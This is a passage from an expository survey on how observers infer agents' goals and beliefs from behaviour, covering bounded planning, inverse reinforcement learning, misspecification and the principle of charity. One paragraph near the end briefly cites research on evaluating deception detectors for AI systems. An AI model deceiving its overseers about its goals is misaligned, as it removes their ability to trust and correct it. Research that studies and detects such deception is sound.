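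The inferred computation budgets suggest that the weakest speakers used words literally, while stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, the budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. The link with time is good evidence that the budgets reflect computation. The link with the player's rating is weaker evidence, because the model evaluates positions in the same way for all players, so a player who judges positions better might appear to search more.

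### Goals that nobody has listed

All these methods start from a known purpose, such as winning at chess, or from a short list of possible purposes. Real observers usually have to think of the possibilities themselves. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and knows only that the goal is an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words.

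Their method adds a source of guesses to SIPS. Suppose the agent puts *i* on top of *nk*. The observer uses a simple model of English spelling to guess "pink" and adds it to his hypotheses. The agent then puts *t* on top of *p*. Someone who wanted to spell "pink" would have no reason to bury the letter she needed next, so the observer gives the word much less weight and probably discards it. When he weighs a new guess, he divides by the probability of generating it from the spelling model, so that a word gains no advantage just because it comes to mind easily.

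Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested 100 people on 16 problems and excluded about a fifth of the responses, because those participants never changed their guesses or never removed any. They scored the overlap between people's guesses and each method's on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many hypotheses it kept. A method that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and methods that guessed from spelling alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two groups of people overlapped by 0.44, so the new method still did not capture a good deal of human guessing.

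The closest match came from keeping only two hypotheses at a time. With so few, the method made some of the mistakes that people make. When the first moves misleadingly suggested "atom" or "custom", both people and the method held on to those words for too long. An observer with limited computation can therefore get stuck on the wrong goal because they have not thought of the right one.

This study gives less support to detailed models of the agent's limits. The estimates matched people's judgments better when the observer assumed a larger planning budget, and slightly worse when the observer used a more sophisticated model of the agent's search. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not model another person's search in detail when there are many possible goals.

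### Limited planning in research of 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the Boltzmann rule. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies it to the estimated cost of a plan, starting from the situation the agent believes she is in. The 2024 word-stacking model applies it to costs estimated by a limited search. In both, the noise is in the agent's choice given the estimated costs, and the model separately represents why those estimates may be wrong. The short-sighted agent in the two-goal example works the same way.

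Other researchers still start from optimal plans. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a way to recognise goals by comparing the costs of two optimal plans for each goal, much as Ramírez and Geffner did in 2010. This approach remains convenient because an observer can use any standard planner without knowing how the agent thinks.

Open-ended goals have become more elaborate. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, represents a goal as a short program. The program can specify subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints, so "stack the blocks from largest to smallest" could be a goal even if nobody had listed it. The method allows for bounded rationality in both the choice of steps and the movements that carry them out.

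*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) also adds limited attention. It models a driver who plans well but with a simplified picture of the road. She tends to include an object if it improves her plan enough to justify the effort, but she may also habitually notice or ignore certain things. A driver from southern California, for example, might ignore ice and drive across an icy patch next to a parked car. An observer who assumes she pays full attention may conclude that she does not mind the risk of a crash. Banerjee and colleagues report that standard inverse reinforcement learning does not reliably recover the behaviour of such drivers.

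Researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 drives. A habit of ignoring traffic cones, which carry a small penalty if hit, was easier to infer than a habit of ignoring parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually attend to one that matters, whatever their habits. The most dangerous habits may therefore be the hardest to detect in ordinary driving.

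In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) ask which tasks reveal an agent's limits. Their simulated agents incur a penalty for uncovering rewards hidden along the branches of a tree, and then choose a path. The agents look one, two or three steps ahead and have limited memory. In a tree two levels deep, an observer identified how far they looked ahead only a third of the time, which is no better than chance, but in a tree five levels deep the observer was right every time.

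No tree was best for every purpose. A six-level tree was expected to give the most information about how far agents looked ahead, although the observer made more mistakes with it than with a five-level tree. Dubey and colleagues also report that, with the smallest tree, the observer always identified one combination of short planning and small memory correctly. This is probably an artefact, because the observer was right only one time in six over all six combinations, the same rate as if it had always guessed that one.

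These results come from simulations, so they show what an observer could learn if the model of the agent were right. They also explain why a Boltzmann model can seem adequate. On a task that is too easy, agents with different limits behave alike, and the observer gains nothing by modelling the limits.

### How long plans and goals last

Models of limited planning represent persistence quite differently from the logics of intention.

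| Model | What the agent keeps | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal | The goal | When she believes it achieved, impossible or, if it has a relevance condition, no longer relevant |
| Boltzmann model | The goal, but no plan | The goal never changes, and she chooses afresh at every step |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2020 | The goal and a partial plan | The goal never changes; she extends the plan when it runs out or does not fit the situation |
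| Alanqary and colleagues | The original goal and a partial plan | As above, but a similar goal may temporarily replace the original |
| Evans and colleagues, naive agent | Her underlying preferences | Her choice changes when a tempting option comes close |

The plans in the 2020 model behave much like Bratman's. They are partial, they guide action, and the agent saves effort by not reconsidering them. She resembles Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent, who reconsiders only after finishing a plan, except that she also reconsiders when surprised. As the model is written, any unanticipated change counts as a surprise, even one unrelated to her goal. The model has no equivalent of the filter that lets Bratman's agents ignore trivial changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word "persistence" for two of the model's parameters, but they mean how long an agent searches before acting.

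The agent gives up her plans more readily than her goals. If she has locked the blue gem out of reach, she keeps it as her goal, whereas on Cohen and Levesque's theory she would have to drop it once she believed that she could never get it. Her behavior is closest to blind commitment. The model avoids the conflict between blind commitment and a belief that the goal is unattainable because it does not represent that belief, only searches that stop finding a route.

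Assuming that an agent's goal is fixed makes failed plans easier to interpret, since the observer does not have to consider a change of mind at every step, but it also prevents the observer from recognising a change of mind when one happens. Alice wanted to go to the café and then wanted a donut, so by Cohen and Levesque's definition she never had a persistent goal of eating at the café, even though she valued that more than the donut. An observer who assumed limited search and a fixed goal would have to explain her whole walk by one destination.

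He would have the same difficulty with the traveller who concludes on her way to the harbour that there is no ferry. When she turns back, he can suppose that she is fetching something she needs for the crossing, or that she never wanted to cross. Under the model, he cannot conclude that she wanted to take the ferry and dropped that goal when she worked out that it was not running.

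## Whether behaviour can settle what an agent wants

An observer who allows for false beliefs and limited planning can explain more of what people do, but will also find more explanations for any one action. For example, a woman who walks to the end of a corridor and turns left may want tea and believe it is on the left, or she may want coffee and believe the coffee is there.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together. For a single action *a*, a goal *g* and a belief *b*, it comes down to

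P(*g*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*g*, *b*) P(*a* | *g*, *b*)

The left turn counts against some combinations, such as wanting tea and believing it is on the right. But it is equally likely under both explanations above, so it does not change their relative probability. If the observer thought the tea explanation twice as likely beforehand, he should still think so. He needs to see something else to tell the two apart.

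| Further observation | If she wants tea | If she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| She sees both drinks side by side | Takes the tea | Takes the coffee |
| She learns, before turning, that there is only tea on the left | Still turns left | Looks elsewhere |
| She turns left and finds only coffee | Turns back | Pours a cup |

In each case the observer knows what she believes about the drinks, so he can infer her goal from what she does next. The same method can reveal a desire for something absent. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes a test by Baker and colleagues in which a hungry student can choose between two food trucks, one of them hidden by a wall. Suppose the student walks past a Korean truck, looks round the wall, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The student was probably hoping for a Mexican truck, the third kind in the test.

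An observer can predict an agent's goals fairly well without modelling its beliefs when most of those beliefs are accurate. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that predicts which of 24 places an agent is heading for. The agent believes that at most five of these places are closed. Removing beliefs from the program hardly affected its predictions, whereas removing the agent's preferences made them much worse. But without beliefs, the program could no longer predict where the agent would go if its beliefs were different.

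All these inferences assume that people try to get what they want. Without an assumption like this, an observer could know everything a person would ever do and still not know what she wants.

### Dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer knows a person's complete *policy*, which is what she would do in every situation. They model this policy as the product of a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The *planner* turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce her policy.

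Suppose the woman has tea every morning and coffee every afternoon, and both drinks are always in plain view. At least three explanations fit this policy exactly:

| Explanation | Morning rewards | Afternoon rewards | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Choose the drink with the higher reward |
| Fully anti-rational | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee −1 | Choose the drink with the lower reward |
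| Indifferent | Both 0 | Both 0 | Choose tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, whatever the rewards |

More natural explanations fit too. For example, she may prefer tea all day but give in to the smell of coffee after lunch. In fact, any reward function fits her policy, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, calls such explanations "prediction-identical". No further data can separate them, so someone who only wants to predict her behaviour can use any of them, but the choice matters to someone who wants to help her. A colleague who accepts the rational explanation will bring her coffee in the afternoon, which is the worse of the two drinks if the anti-rational explanation is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever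 the helper does, there is some reward function on which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why simplicity does not select the right explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

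1. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can be used to generate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation.
3. These three are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits.
4. Another short instruction reverses the sign of the rewards and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever rewards it receives. The correct explanation is therefore about as simple as one on which the person wants exactly the opposite.

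The proof depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express the instructions in steps 2 and 4 briefly, as ordinary ones can. The problem remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length, or if we require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex. An observer could meet the second requirement by explaining the agent's mornings with the indifferent planner and her afternoons with the rational one.

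They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is plausible but informal. The fourth step does not depend on it, and is enough to show that an observer cannot determine from simplicity alone whether someone likes coffee or hates it.

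### When the planner model is slightly wrong

In practice, an observer starts with a planner model that he knows is imperfect. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which imperfections matter. They assume unlimited data and ask when the inferred rewards will have the same best policies as the true ones or, by a stricter standard, rank all policies in the same order.

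| Planner model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann choices | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of β |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much safer than assuming perfect choices. But its guarantee does not cover the short-sighted agent who overlooked a wall on the way to B, because she took the longer route 73% of the time.

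Neither model is robust to an error in the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Suppose a woman avoids a café, and the observer assumes that her discount rate is 0.90. He could explain her behaviour by supposing that she gets a reward of −905 for entering the café and 1,000 for leaving it one step later. A visit would then be worth −905 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −5, so she would stay out. But if her discount rate is actually 0.91, the same rewards make a visit worth −905 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 5, so she would go in.

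Even an observer who had the discount rate right could add large rewards that cancel out in this way without changing the choices predicted for her. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by such additions. The additions cause errors only if the observer gets the discount rate wrong or uses the rewards to predict behaviour in an environment that works differently.

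*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the resulting errors can be. Its scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the agent's discount rate, or about what the agent's actions lead to, has no guarantee of coming within 0.5 of the true rewards. A small error in estimating the policy can also be serious. If someone with almost no preference between tea and coffee chooses tea 50.1% of the time, an observer who estimates 49.9% will conclude that she prefers coffee.

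These results are about what can be guaranteed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. An observer who ruled out rewards of 1,000 for leaving a café would avoid the first mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true ones are still included. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments in which wrong planner models led to large errors and better models reduced them.

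*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent who acts as if she had a reward function close to her real one. The rewards an observer learns then work about as well in new environments as her own behaviour does, but they stay biased however much data the observer collects. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the observer's records may also be incomplete. A doctor's decision can look poor because the file leaves out something she saw at the bedside. The researchers look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make her decisions look optimal.

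### Watching the agent in different environments

An observer with the right model of how an agent plans can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that two environments are enough to determine an agent's rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. It can also help to watch the agent among different people. A man who carries boxes for his sister may enjoy lifting or may want to help her, and what he does among strangers can help show which. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that even an observer who knows how altruistic people are must watch them in several groups to determine their other rewards.

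Beliefs cause a similar difficulty even when the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of a good result. It has learned that the first treatment works for 60% of patients and the second for 40%. Doctors now want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Two models of how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the system has seen:

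| Model the system may have learned | First treatment, with the other drug | Second treatment, with the other drug |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 80% |

The system would choose the first treatment under one model and the second under the other, and its past behaviour does not show which model it has. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments narrows down the models it could have, and sometimes lets an observer rule out a choice. For a bounded agent that notices only large differences in value, the observer needs a wider margin before ruling out a choice. An observer who does not know how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one cannot rule out any choice.

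Varying the environment can therefore resolve many kinds of ambiguity, but not the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the anti-rational explanation fits all of that behaviour.

### Asking the agent or looking inside it

The observer could ask the woman in the corridor what she wants. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) recommends asking agents to explain their decisions, after finding that actions revealed their motivations almost perfectly but their belief systems less than half the time. Assuming she is sincere and knows what she wants, the answer "tea" is good evidence that she wants tea. But her answer is also behaviour, so an anti-rational explanation can account for it too. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

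Evidence about how an agent reaches her decisions is more promising, because two agents may behave alike for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player whose hand can be beaten by only one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent has been betting very confidently. She could fold, but she calls, which means she stays in and they compare hands.

| What she may want | How she estimates her chance of winning | When she calls |
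|---|---|---|
| To win money | From the cards | When she will probably win |
| To flatter her opponent by losing to him | From how confidently he bets | When she will probably lose |

An observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or the opponent's behaviour, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. This would distinguish two exactly opposite goals. However, he would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A programmer's labels make that plausible for a machine, though they can be wrong, and a human brain has no labels. (For a person, it would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knew her opponent's cards.)

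### Assumptions about rationality

People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer given a short list of them might be able to infer the rest from data.

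Some philosophers go further and hold that there would be nothing to infer without such assumptions. W. V. Quine imagined a translator who must learn an unknown language only by watching its speakers and their surroundings. He concluded that no translation would be uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Quine's student Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must follow a principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. According to *Conceptual schemes* (Lepore 1998), any interpreter who succeeds by this method will find that the speaker's beliefs are largely like his own.

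On Davidson's view, the anti-rational explanation is not a serious rival to the rational one. Suppose a woman recognises coffee, can easily have it, and avoids it every morning. If she also has no tendency to seek it, to say she wants it or to feel disappointed without it, it is hard to see how any state of hers could be a desire for coffee. Dennett's intentional stance also assumes rationality from the start. This approach seems the best answer to the most extreme explanations, and it does not require the observer to prove that people are rational before interpreting them.

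The principle of charity is less helpful with ordinary mistakes. A woman who likes a change after lunch and one who prefers tea but gives in to the smell of coffee are both largely rational, so the principle does not help us choose between them. People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

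Charity can also mislead an observer about bounded agents if he applies it too generously. He may then suppose that the ferry traveller already knows there is no ferry. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, by which an interpreter attributes to another person the attitudes he would have had in that person's circumstances. This makes it easier to recognise reasonable false beliefs, but not slow reasoning.

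There may also be no single right answer about what an agent wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of an AI system. It adds that several attributions of goals and beliefs may predict the system's behaviour equally well, with no fact about which is correct.

### What the rules of intention add

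The logics of intention make more specific assumptions than the principle of charity. Suppose an observer watches the woman at four moments on her walk, and at each moment her goal is either tea or coffee. There are 16 possible sequences of goals. If her goal is persistent, and the observer knows that she has learned nothing that would let her drop it, only two sequences are left. If she might have learned something relevant between the second and third moments, there are four.

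Coherence rules narrow down which goals she might have by connecting goals to beliefs. Under the realism rule, she cannot choose to have tea if she believes there is none. If a colleague calls out that the tea has run out and she turns left anyway, the observer can conclude that she is not going for tea, provided that she heard the colleague, believed the news and understood what it meant for her plan.

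A bounded agent may fail to do any of these things. Suppose the observer initially considers tea and coffee equally likely, and thinks that 30% of people going for tea would carry on after the announcement. If everyone going for coffee would also carry on, then seeing the agent carry on lowers the probability that the agent wants tea to 0.23. An observer who treated realism as a strict rule would put it at zero, and no later observation could raise it, even if the agent did want tea.

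The rule about persistence can mislead an observer in the same way. Alice gave in to a donut. If an observer insisted that she had a persistent goal of reaching the café, he would have to attribute to her a belief she did not have, such as that the café was closed.

These rules also allow most versions of the anti-rational explanation. They exclude an agent who intends to take tea now and deliberately takes coffee, since Rao and Georgeff require her to attempt what she intends. But the rewards may represent what she values before she forms an intention. Suppose she always adopts the goal she values least and then pursues it competently. After lunch she decides on coffee, walks to the machine, tries another if the first is broken, and drops the goal once she has a cup. She has followed every rule about persistence and coherence. An indifferent agent could behave the same way if she adopted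 her goals by routine.

This is possible because the logics mainly govern goals that an agent has already adopted. The rules can therefore help an observer discover that the woman intends to have coffee and predict what she will do if the machine is broken. To conclude that coffee is good for her by her own standards, he needs a further assumption about how her choices reflect what she values.

The rules are also normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and behaviour alone cannot confirm them. If someone seems to give up a goal for no reason, an observer can always suppose that her beliefs changed in a way he didn't see. If the agent is a robot, the observer may be able to check its program to see when it drops a goal. With people, an experimenter could assign goals, tell participants when those goals become impossible, and count how many keep pursuing them. The observer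 in the corridor could then use that proportion instead of guessing 30%, as long as people pursue their own goals much as they pursue assigned ones.
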